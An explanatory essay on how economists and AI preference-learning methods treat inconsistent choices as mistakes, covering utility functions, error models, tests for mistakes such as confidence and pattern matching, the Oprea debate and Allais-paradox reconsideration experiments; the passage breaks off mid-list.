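# Treating noisy or irrational choices as mistakes when learning what people want

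## Choices, utility functions and what it means to call a choice a mistake

Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers often need to know what a person wants, and they infer it mainly from what the person chooses. But the same person, offered the same two things, may take one today and the other tomorrow. A common approach is to treat some choices as mistakes, meaning choices that fail to serve what the person wants, and to infer the person's wants from the rest. Economists use this approach to measure welfare, and designers of recommendation systems and AI models use versions of it to learn what their users value. It gives considerable power to whoever decides which choices to discount.

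### From choices to a utility function

A utility function gives each option a number that represents how much a person wants it. In its simplest form, u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Only the order matters, so scores of 2 and 1 represent the same preference as scores of 200 and 1. To learn how much more the person wants A than B, a modeller needs further evidence, usually choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between getting a piece of fruit for sure and a coin flip that gives them either cake or nothing, their utility for the fruit is halfway between their utilities for nothing and cake. Machine-learning researchers call the same object a reward function.

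Such a score can represent only some patterns of wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a ranking must be complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, the score would have to satisfy u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(juice) > u(tea), which is impossible.

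Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the method. As Da Silva and Bonini (2026) explain in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. This inference is useful only with a consistency rule. The best known is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses A when B is available should not choose B on another occasion when A is available. When choices obey rules of this kind, a modeller can use them to rank the options and then assign numbers to the ranking, producing a utility function. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*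 (2025), standard welfare economics also identifies a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the stable preferences that choices reveal, so it treats the utility function as a measure of how well the person is doing.

### One hundred lunches

Suppose someone eats 100 lunches in a canteen where dessert is either fruit or cake. On 50 days the cake is visible on the counter. On the other 50 it is out of sight, but anyone can ask for it.

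| | Fruit | Cake | Lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake out of sight | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cake in sight | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All lunches | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The numbers are invented, but the setting comes from *Libertarian Paternalism*, where Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food influences what customers take.

The person chooses between the same two desserts every day but doesn't always pick the same one, which violates the weak axiom. If each lunch reveals a strict preference, this person prefers fruit to cake 60 times and cake to fruit 40 times, and no score can represent both. A more lenient definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, counts A as at least as good as B if the person ever takes A when B is available. This removes the contradiction, but each dessert then counts as at least as good as the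 other, so the two get equal scores. Those scores don't reflect the 60–40 split or the effect of seeing the cake. More generally, according to the entry on utility extraction at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, methods that assume consistent behaviour can extract only trivial utility functions from real decisions.

To get more than that, the modeller has to add an error model, an assumption about how a person's utility produces choices and how it sometimes fails to. The mildest one treats inconsistency as noise around a fixed utility. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, start from the finding that people are consistent in only about 75–85% of risky choices. Two common sources they name are that a person's utility may itself vary with circumstances, or that it may stay fixed while the answers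 vary because of limited attention, mood or a misread question. Their model deals with the second. Each option has a fixed score, a random amount is added to it at the moment of choice, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Contradictory choices then become informative, because the person picks the higher-scoring option more often, and the larger the gap in scores, the more often they pick it.

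Noise of this kind alone cannot explain the canteen table. If the position of the cake made no difference, a 60–40 split overall would put roughly 30 fruit lunches and 20 cake lunches in each half. A gap as wide as the actual one would arise by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand such tables. So the sight of the cake, or something that goes with it, affects the choice. Perhaps the canteen puts cake on the counter on cold days, for example. Economists call a feature a frame if it changes the choice but not what is on offer.

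### Kinds of deviation

*Random error* is a deviation from the best option that follows no pattern and averages out over many choices. For example, a person talking to a colleague at lunch might pick up the wrong dessert, but over many lunches they will still most often pick the one they want. The assumption that errors are random is convenient, and it holds up better for groups than for individuals. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) tests it on subjects who both chose between options and stated what the options were worth to them. The rate at which subjects took the safe option looked largely consistent with stable preferences plus noise when the prediction used only an estimate of the population's average preference, but often did not when the prediction also used each subject's own stated valuation.

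*Systematic bias* pushes choices in the same direction each time the circumstances recur, so more data do not help. Observing a thousand lunches with cake in view would only increase confidence in a wrong conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as roughly the best choice plus noise may predict future smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

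The bias they study most closely is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and then flattens out. Suppose a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person then prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. So the person plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

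Evans and colleagues built this bias into a model that infers preferences from behaviour, and applied it to three walks to lunch. Two ended at a donut shop and one at a vegetarian café, which the walker reached by a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop. A model without the bias infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model with the bias assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, because a detour to avoid a donut shop makes sense only for someone who would rather not give in to temptation. The researchers then showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% of the answers favoured the café, with a margin of 7 points either way. That is too close to half to establish a majority, but it does show that people do not simply assume that the option chosen most often is the one most wanted.

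A *false belief* is different again, because the choice can be sensible given what the person thinks. In another of these scenarios, the walker passes a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café. Several participants inferred that the walker had set out for noodles, expecting the shop to be open, and settled for the café on finding it shut. If so, the walk is evidence that the walker likes noodles, even though they never ate any. Similarly, a canteen customer who wrongly believes the cake has sold out may want cake but choose something else.

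*Change of taste* involves no mistake. If the 60 fruit lunches had all come before the 40 cake lunches, the obvious explanation would be that the person had come to like cake better, and a single utility function for all 100 lunches would describe neither period. A change of taste is easy to confuse with a change of belief. Someone who stops buying fluoride toothpaste may have stopped believing that it prevents cavities, whereas someone who stops buying a brand of mustard may simply be tired of it. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, are compatible with stable preferences and changing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this can explain every case. The dispute matters in practice because a modeller who mistakes a new taste for a new false belief will correct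 something that needs no correction.

A *wish for variety* can also be mistaken for inconsistency. A person who wants a mixture of desserts over the week seems to contradict themselves only because the modeller scores each dessert separately. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations for why a walker went into a donut shop after earlier trips to the café. Variety was one of the explanations, but temptation got the highest ratings.

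All of this assumes that the person choosing has a preference, which the choice either expresses or fails to express. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether this holds for the people whose judgements help to train AI models. Survey respondents often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. They grant that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may well have a weak preference for A. But the usual models of noisy choice do not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, and whose choices therefore cannot be mistakes.

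### Rival readings of the canteen data

The table could mean that the person wants fruit and chose cake by mistake all 40 times. The error rate would then be one in five when the cake was out of sight and three in five when it was in sight, and it is hard to call a choice a mistake when the person makes it more than half the time.

Temptation is a better candidate. The person wants fruit but gives in when they see cake. If the cake had stayed out of sight, they would presumably have chosen it at about 10 of the second 50 lunches, as in the first 50, instead of 30, so about 20 of those cakes were mistakes.

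Another possibility is that the person's appetite varies. They want cake on some days and not on others, and seeing a good cake can make them want it. The desire is real and eating the cake satisfies it, so none of these lunch choices is a mistake.

The last reading reverses the temptation story. Perhaps the person prefers cake but forgets about it when it is not on the counter. Then the lunches with cake in sight show what the person wants, and about 20 of the *fruit* lunches on the other days are mistakes. Economists call it limited consideration when people choose only among the options that come to mind.

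The same gap of 20 lunches can therefore count as evidence that the person chose cake too often or too rarely, and the corrected utility function ranks fruit first in the former case and cake first in the latter. Fitting the data more closely may not settle which reading is right. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) lists several mechanisms that economists have proposed for variable choice, including random attention, limited consideration and deliberate randomisation, but does not use predictive success to choose between them. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) also reports earlier theoretical findings that several models of imperfectly rational choice are indistinguishable from models of rational choice.

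### Why correct choices at all

Although correcting choices leaves much room for error, a modeller has a reason to do it, because raw behaviour includes slips and misunderstandings that the person would disown. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise correction in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but they accept one example of a mistake. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and consumers often fail to pick the cheapest, though hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity.

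Thaler and Sunstein describe a case with more at stake. Employees brought in statements of their retirement investments and then compared the income to expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the other two mimicked the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Anyone who took these employees' original choices as the last word on their wishes would be giving most of them something they did not like better than the alternative. (The comparison is itself a choice under one particular presentation, so it does not reveal their wishes with certainty either.)

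The opposite risk is that the label "mistake" expresses the modeller's idea of what people should want. Inconsistent choices show that something is wrong, but not which choice is the mistake. Infante and colleagues recall an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It is hard to defend both figures, but we can't tell from the data whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They make the same point about workers who chose a snack a week ahead and were more likely to pick the unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but that doesn't show that the workers should have chosen an apple over a Mars bar. Mistakes are easier to identify with energy tariffs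 because price ranks them independently of anyone's tastes. Fruit and cake have no such ranking, and a modeller who thinks people ought to eat more fruit will readily interpret choosing cake as giving in to temptation.

Calling the choice a mistake also changes how the correction looks. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is openly paternalistic, overriding the child's choice for the child's own good, and doesn't need to pretend that the child is confused about liking chocolate. If the parent instead calls the child's wish for chocolate an error, limiting it looks like helping the child get what the child really wants.

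A modeller who goes ahead anyway has three questions to answer, in this order:

1. Which choices are mistakes? The definition threatens to go round in a circle, because a mistake is a choice that conflicts with what the person wants, and what the person wants is supposed to emerge from the choices that are not mistakes. Some evidence or principle from outside the choices has to break the circle.
2. What utility remains once those choices have lost some or all of their weight? The answer depends on the error model as well as on the counts.
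3. Should anyone act on it? A modeller could be confident that the canteen customer prefers fruit and still have no business moving the cake, particularly if the harm from a wrong reading exceeds the gain from a right one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for instance, endorses correcting people's preferences in order to measure their welfare, and has serious reservations about using nudges to steer what they do.

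## Choosing a test for what counts as a mistake

Economists look for signs of mistakes that they can detect without already knowing what a person wants, such as a misunderstood option or two choices that contradict each other. They discard the choices that show these signs and infer what the person wants from the rest, which they call the *welfare-relevant domain*.

Failing a test is a reason to discard a choice, but a choice that passes may still contain a mistake of another kind. For this reason, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, worry more about false positives, where a test flags a sound choice, than about false negatives, where it misses a mistake. Another test may catch a mistake that the first one missed, but no later test restores a choice that was wrongly discarded. They also think anyone who wants to overrule a free choice should have to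 meet a high standard of proof.

This reasoning assumes that other tests exist. If none of them catches a mistake, it stays in the domain and looks like a preference. It also matters which choices a test wrongly flags. In the canteen example, the customer took fruit at 60 lunches and cake at 40. A test that wrongly discarded a random fifth of the lunches would leave about 48 fruit and 32 cake, which is the same ratio. A test that wrongly discarded 20 cake lunches would leave 60 fruit and 20 cake, and the customer would seem to favour fruit by three to one instead of three to two.

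### Improvable choices

Bernheim and colleagues ask whether a choice is *improvable* and avoid the word "mistake". A choice is improvable if it differs from what a planner would choose with the same information as the person, full knowledge of what the person values, and a perfect ability to work out the best option. Suppose someone picks a phone tariff by a rule of thumb because comparing all forty would take an evening. If the evening is worth more to them than the saving from a better tariff, they have made no mistake. But the choice is still improvable, and a modeller who treats it as a considered preference for that tariff may well be wrong.

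They then divide the ways a choice can go wrong into three kinds. Let X be the set of available options, F the consequences of each option, and u the person's real objectives. The best choice is the option in X whose consequences score highest on u.

- In a failure of characterisation, the person has the wrong idea of the options or of their consequences. A canteen customer who thinks the cake has sold out is choosing from a smaller set than X.
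- In a failure of judgement, the person understands the options but ranks their consequences by some other objective, v, instead of u.
- In a failure of optimisation, the person has the right picture and the right objective, but doesn't find or doesn't pick the best option.

Any of these makes the decision process improvable. The choice itself may still be the right one, by luck.

### Can anyone prove a failure of judgement?

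Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove a failure of judgement. Their example is the claim that people consume too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. A researcher might show that drinkers care about their health but don't consider it when they buy, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't understand how the risks affect the length and quality of their lives. But these are all failures of characterisation, not judgement. If a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the researcher has no further fact to show that the drinker is mistaken. Bernheim had taken a similar position in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), which argues that economic research calls people's judgements into question only when it shows that they misunderstand how options lead to outcomes.

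The argument is persuasive against an outsider who has different priorities, but weaker when the contrary evidence comes from the drinker. Imagine someone who knows all the facts, says every morning that their health matters more to them than soda, and buys a soda every afternoon. We could call this a failure of optimisation (they have the right objective and don't act on it) or a failure of judgement (in the afternoon they use the wrong objective), and their behaviour might look the same either way. The conflict is evidence that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the morning statement or the afternoon purchase is right. A narrower form of the argument therefore still holds, because the modeller needs a further principle to decide between them, for instance that calm judgements count for more than hungry ones.

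A modeller can also easily shift the line between judgement and characterisation. A soda drinker may be able to recite the statistics on diabetes, and the modeller can still insist that they don't really grasp what living with it would be like. If the modeller accepts only giving up soda as proof of having grasped it, they are relabelling a supposed failure of judgement as a failure of characterisation. The distinction protects the drinker only if the modeller decides in advance which facts people need to know, and then accepts the choices of those who know them.

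### Tests based on beliefs, choices and expert opinion

The leading test looks for *misunderstanding of the options*. It needs evidence of what the person believed when choosing, which can be their answer to a direct question about the options or a sign that they don't understand a general principle behind them, such as how interest compounds. The modeller can check facts without judging the person's values, but still has to choose which facts to check. A canteen customer who can't say how many calories the cake contains has misunderstood something only if they care about calories. Asking about calories therefore wrongly flags people who don't care about them, while not asking misses people who do care and have the number wrong.

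A *dominated choice* is one where another option was at least as good in every respect that matters to the person, and better in at least one. Examples include paying more for the same electricity, and paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance of $25. This test is hard to dispute where it applies, because the modeller doesn't need to know how the person weighs one respect against another. It wrongly counts a choice as a mistake when the modeller has left out a respect that matters, as when a customer stays with a more expensive electricity supplier for its better customer service. It also applies to few of the choices that people argue about, such as the choice between fruit and cake, where neither option dominates the other.

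*Broken axioms* show up only across several choices, and the modeller needs to assume nothing about tastes to spot them. The trouble, as with the two prices for a coffee mug, is that the test doesn't identify the culprit. It can also flag people who hardly care which option they get. Bernheim and colleagues looked at 1,614 cases in which the same subject had twice chosen between a given lottery and a safer alternative, whose prize was $2 higher on one occasion. In 6% of cases the subject took the lottery when the alternative was better and the alternative when it was worse. That is inconsistent, but someone who was close to indifferent both times lost almost nothing by it. (Some experiments go further and let people revise choices that break a rule they accept.)

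*Reversals between frames* occur in the canteen problem. To identify one, the modeller needs to observe the same choice under two presentations, and then has to decide which presentation distorts the choice before excluding any data. If the modeller drops the lunches with cake in sight, the remaining data show a person who takes cake 20% of the time. Dropping the other lunches instead raises that figure to 60%. The frame may also carry information, for instance if the canteen displays only fresh cake. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) discusses Bernheim and Rangel's alternative, which ranks options without deciding which choices are mistakes.

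*Departure from expert opinion* requires a group of people who know the options better than the chooser does. If pharmacists buy the cheap version of a painkiller for themselves, other shoppers who pay extra for the brand probably don't know that the contents are the same. This works because pharmacists and other shoppers want much the same thing from a painkiller, but experts and other people may want different things from dessert. A dietitian might call all 40 cake lunches mistakes, but dietitians are experts in what cake does to the body and have no special knowledge of how much the customer should enjoy lunch. This test is the most likely of all these tests to replace the person's wishes with somebody else's.

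### Low confidence and matching patterns

Two newer tests could catch a wider range of mistakes. In one, the *confidence test*, people rate their confidence in each choice, and the choices with low ratings are discarded. Psychologists have compared confidence with performance since the 1880s, and in perceptual tasks people who feel unsure are often wrong. People may also sense that they have chosen badly when nobody else could tell. High confidence is weak evidence that a choice was right, since people often hold misconceptions firmly, but the test uses only the low ratings.

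The *pattern-matching test* helps judge whether a puzzling pattern in people's choices is a mistake when it might instead reflect taste. The researcher builds a similar task that has a right answer and checks whether people make errors that follow the same pattern. If they do, the researcher concludes that the original pattern is probably an error too.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, applied this test to some of the best-known findings about risk. People tend to value a small chance of winning at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, and for losses the tendencies reverse. Economists call this the fourfold pattern, and many attribute it to taste, meaning that people dislike some risks and enjoy others. Oprea showed subjects sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the subject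 would receive the money in one randomly chosen box. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, the subject would receive the average of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at anything other than $22.50 is an error, whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

The 184 subjects in the main treatment still made the error, in the familiar directions. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong, although the mirrors involved no real losses. People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of subjects showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Among students playing for five times the money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and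 loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely errors people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that economists should not build them into measures of welfare. He allows that people may have real attitudes to risk, but concludes that their valuations of lotteries are a poor guide to them.

### An experiment with all three tests

Bernheim and colleagues compared the comprehension, confidence and pattern-matching tests in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices between two bags of coloured tickets.

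Half of the possible tasks were risky. In an *unmixed* task, one bag paid a guaranteed amount and the other was a lottery that paid $30 with some probability. If the probability was 80%, the lottery was worth $24 on average, and the guaranteed amount was either $25 or $23. Because the guaranteed amount was above the lottery's average about as often as below it, someone who cared only about averages would take it about half the time. Taking it more often is a sign of risk aversion.

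A *mixed* task divided both probabilities by five, so the choice was between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, this should not change which option a person prefers. If winning nothing has zero utility, preferring a sure $25 to an 80% chance of $30 means that u($25) > 0.8 × u($30), and multiplying both sides by 0.2 preserves the inequality. In practice, people tend to choose the safer option less often in mixed tasks, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

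The other half of the tasks were risk-free copies. All the tickets in a bag paid the same amount, but the screen showed some amounts as formulas, such as 0.8 × $30. The subject only had to pick the larger amount, so each task had a right answer.

To test comprehension, the researchers had subjects fill in a table for each bag with the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. Two-thirds of the subjects did this just before each choice, and the rest did it after making all their choices. Those who filled in the tables before choosing took the safe option in 74% of unmixed risky tasks, and 15 percentage points less often in mixed ones. They got 11% of the tables for risky tasks wrong. Subjects with correct tables were slightly more cautious than those with errors, taking the safe option in 75% of unmixed tasks, compared with 67%. They should have been less cautious if misunderstanding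 caused the caution. The common ratio effect was also larger among those who understood, at 15 percentage points, compared with 8.

How much this proves depends on how many mistakes the tables miss, which the risk-free tasks can show. In those tasks, subjects picked the smaller amount 11% of the time, and the tables missed about a quarter of these errors. The researchers expect the tables to miss more when real risk makes the choice harder.

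The tables also produced false alarms. When a subject's table for a risk-free task contained an error, the subject still chose the larger amount 65% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50% with two options, so some of these subjects must have understood enough to choose correctly. For example, someone who miscalculates $24 as $24.30 can still see that $25 is more. Bernheim and colleagues aren't troubled by these cases, because they attribute a right choice based on a misunderstanding to pure chance. The false alarms had little effect in the risky tasks, where discarding the flagged choices moved the share of safe choices only from 74% to 75%.

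### Opposite conclusions from the same choices

For the confidence and pattern-matching tests, the researchers used the subjects who filled in their tables at the end, so that the tables could not influence their choices. These subjects rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100.

Subjects were more confident when they had chosen the safe option. Treating every confidence rating below 50 as a sign that the choice could be improved excludes 11% of the choices involving risk. Subjects took the safe option in 43% of the excluded choices, compared with 78% of the rest. The common ratio effect was 19 points among the remaining choices but reversed, to minus 15 points, among the excluded ones. Under the confidence test, then, caution is a real preference and the mistake is not being cautious enough.

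Pattern matching leads to the opposite conclusion. In the risk-free tasks, these subjects picked the smaller amount 24% of the time, and their errors resembled caution. They chose the bag that corresponded to the safe option in 64% of unmixed tasks, compared with 76% when there was real risk. The gap between unmixed and mixed tasks was 14 points without risk and 17 points with it. Since nobody has a reason to be cautious about a certain payment, the caution in the risky tasks is also an error by this test.

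A modeller who used confidence to identify mistakes would therefore infer a more risk-averse utility function than the raw choices show, while one who used pattern matching would remove most of the risk aversion.

### What people meant by low confidence

To find out why the tests disagreed, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new subjects to explain their low ratings and offered them eight possible reasons. Four implied that the subject might be able to choose better: not understanding the options, possibly misapplying one's own criteria, not having thought through what one wants, and relying on a shortcut. The other four did not imply this: seeing more than one reasonable way to value the options, not knowing how an outcome will feel, knowing that a gamble may turn out badly, and being nearly indifferent. The researchers illustrated each reason with a story about a man choosing between two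 social events, and 83% of subjects then passed a quiz on telling them apart.

For risky choices, the top-rated reason implied a possible improvement in only 22% of cases and did not in 87%, with ties pushing the total above 100%. In half of all cases, the top reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes an 80% chance of $30 over a sure $23 may be quite certain they want the gamble, yet report low confidence because they may win nothing. The confidence test then discards the choice. Most of the choices it wrongly discards are gambles, which is why the remaining choices look so cautious.

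Perhaps the question was too vague. The researchers asked 349 people more precisely how certain they were that the option was their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. Reasons that implied a possible improvement rose to 38%, but reasons that didn't still ranked first in 81% of cases.

These are people's reports about their own reasons, and some subjects clearly misread the list. An estimated 26% of those who had taken the *safe* option in unmixed tasks still attributed their doubts mainly to the riskiness of their choice, compared with 50% of those who had taken the gamble. But distrusting these reports doesn't justify the confidence test, because it depends on a vaguer report by the same people.

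### Why the patterns matched

Matching patterns in risky and risk-free choices can have several causes, and only some of them suggest that the risky choices are mistakes. If people make the same arithmetic error in both kinds of task, their risky choices could be improved. But if people mistake the risk-free tasks for lotteries, they will apply their ordinary caution to both. That is an error in the risk-free tasks, but it isn't evidence that caution is a mistake when the risk is real.

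Critics had already raised this possibility about Oprea's experiment. *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of his subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries in the usual uneven way. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks prices at random will usually price a 10% chance of $25 above its expected value of $2.50, because most of the scale lies above that, and will usually price a 90% chance below its expected value of $22.50. In Oprea's data, 21% of subjects gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for the 10% chance than for the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

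Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the critics' result depends on using the median. Even among the subjects with no errors, the average valuation of mirrors deviated in the usual directions, and mirror errors still predicted behaviour with lotteries. He also says that the questions were there to train people, and that error rates fell as subjects received feedback. Both descriptions of the data can be true, because the typical careful subject priced mirrors correctly while a minority erred, mostly in one direction. But careless answers would also tend in that direction, and a person who is careless with mirrors is likely to be careless with lotteries, so neither the direction of the errors nor the correlation shows that people misjudge lotteries when they are paying attention.

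Subjects in the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues made safe choices 64% of the time. Random answers would have given 50%, so random error alone doesn't explain the result. The comprehension tables suggest that subjects systematically mistook some risk-free tasks for lotteries. Those who filled in the tables before choosing described 12% of the risk-free tasks as if they were lotteries, but only 1% of the risky tasks as risk-free. They chose the "safe" bag in 71% of the risk-free tasks that they took for lotteries and in 53% of the other risk-free tasks, close to the 50% that correct answers would give.

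The researchers also tried to prevent the confusion. In one follow-up with 300 people, they put a reminder in a red box on the screen that the task involved no risk. In another, with 1,200 people, they used Oprea's format, with and without a similar reminder. In the table below, "Gap" is how many percentage points more often people chose the safe option in unmixed tasks than in mixed ones.

| | Risky: safe option, unmixed | Risky: gap | Risk-free: "safe" option, unmixed | Risk-free: gap | Risk-free: wrong answers |
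|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, tables after choosing | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 | 24% |
| Main experiment, tables before choosing | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 | 11% |
| Reminder of no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 | 20% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 | 31% |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 | 27% |

Caution about real risk barely changes from row to row, but the caution people show in risk-free tasks shrinks whenever the design helps them see that there is no risk. In Oprea's format, wrong answers remain common even with the reminder, but they no longer favour the "safe" bag by much.

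Two of Oprea's defences fare badly in these data. He had argued that feedback on the quiz cured the initial confusion. In the main experiment, subjects who made an error on a risk-free practice table, and received a correction, went on to mistake 27% of the risk-free tasks for lotteries, compared with 5% for the other subjects. He had also suggested that quiz errors mark out inattentive people who take shortcuts everywhere. If so, the attentive subjects should have been less cautious in the risky tasks too, but they took the safe option more often than the rest, 77% of the time against 71%. (In his own data Oprea finds a small difference the other way.)

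People's reports of their methods also suggest that they approached the risky and risk-free tasks differently. In the experiment with the red box, 82% reported doing calculations in the risk-free tasks, but only 48% did in the risky ones. Those who reported calculating in the risk-free tasks chose the "safe" bag in 55% of them, but took the safe option in 78% of the unmixed risky tasks. They hardly made errors when there was no risk, so such errors can't explain their caution about lotteries.

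A little of the pattern remains after all this, and some of that seems to come from people distrusting their own arithmetic. In another experiment, 300 subjects had to work out the amounts before choosing, and in unmixed tasks they got 91% of them right. They took the bag that needed no calculation 94% of the time when their own figures showed it was worth more, but took the other bag only 74% of the time when their figures showed that one was worth more. They treated a sum they had just done as a kind of gamble. That was a mistake in the risk-free task, but it is no reason to discard their choices between real lotteries.

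One result from the experiment with Oprea's format fits less well. People who did the risk-free tasks before the lotteries took the safe option in only 66% of unmixed risky tasks, and their common ratio effect almost vanished, at 0.7 points. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that fatigue or carry-over from the earlier tasks may be responsible. Practice in working out averages may also have led some people to value the lotteries by their averages. If so, part of the usual caution comes from not having calculated the average. The failure of the pattern-matching test removes one argument for calling risk aversion a mistake, but it doesn't establish that all risk aversion is a considered preference.

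Trying out confidence as a test for mistakes on tasks with right answers would have been a misleading guide to how it works on choices that have none. In the risk-free tasks, confident subjects were more often right (a correlation of 0.25), so the test would have looked useful. In the unmixed risky tasks, confidence was mainly related to choosing the safer option (a correlation of 0.30) and almost unrelated to choosing the higher average payout. A narrower question might do better, and the researchers suggest excluding choices when people say they are unsure that they understood the options. They doubt that subtler questions about how a person decided would be reliable enough, because subjects may not interpret them as intended.

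## Asking people whether they would change the choice

When two of a person's choices conflict, a modeller can point out the conflict and ask what the person wants to do about it. The person may change one of the choices, reject the rule that says they conflict, or change nothing. This *reconsideration* method is appealing because people decide for themselves whether they made a mistake. But someone else designs the question they answer, and researchers who designed it differently have reached opposite conclusions.

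### The dispute over the independence axiom

The method grew out of an argument about one axiom. At a 1952 conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais challenged a group of American theorists, including Leonard Savage, who held that a rational person maximises expected utility. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reconstructs the debate and Allais's example, which consists of two choices between lotteries. The lotteries are easiest to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

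| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky option | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais thought that a prudent person could reasonably take the sure 100 million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Under expected utility theory, these answers contradict each other. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so they give no reason to prefer either, and without them the two choices are identical. The first answer implies that 0.11 × u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Together, the answers violate the *independence axiom*, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions,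 should not reverse a person's preference between them.

Savage first gave the answers that Allais favoured. After thinking it over, he changed his answers to fit the axiom, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Allais also relied on reflection, but expected a different result. As Mongin reads him, Allais was making a claim about what rational people choose, and proposed to test it by observing people known for their good judgement, though in practice he mostly asked decision theorists.

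Later researchers asked other people whether they would change their choices. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people written arguments for both positions and then interviewed them. They moved towards the axiom during the interviews, but an interviewer who explains an axiom may also persuade people to accept it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices in 1974. In that round, 17 of their 29 subjects chose the way Allais had. In another experiment, they had new subjects rate the arguments before making any choices. These subjects tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then to choose in line with the axiom.

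Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results. The first has held up better, since *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger experiments that confirm it. In one, 147 people made both choices for real money. Those who had broken the axiom then read Savage's argument against doing so, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument against following it. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern. The overall rate of violations stayed at about 41%.

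A researcher who had presented only Savage's argument would have seen it persuade half of the violators, and might have concluded that their original choices were mistakes. But Allais's argument persuaded a third of the people who followed the axiom, so by the same reasoning they had followed it by mistake. Some of the violators were also easy to persuade. Half of the 32 people who accepted Savage's argument had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern, taking the risky option first and the safer one second, a pattern that nobody defends.

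### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

People may feel less pressure to comply with a rule if they have chosen it themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) built an experiment around this idea in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Most of the 110 subjects were students at Ohio State University.

In the first part, subjects read a series of rules, which the researchers explained with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, subjects decided whether the experimenters should apply it to a choice on their behalf or let them choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms:

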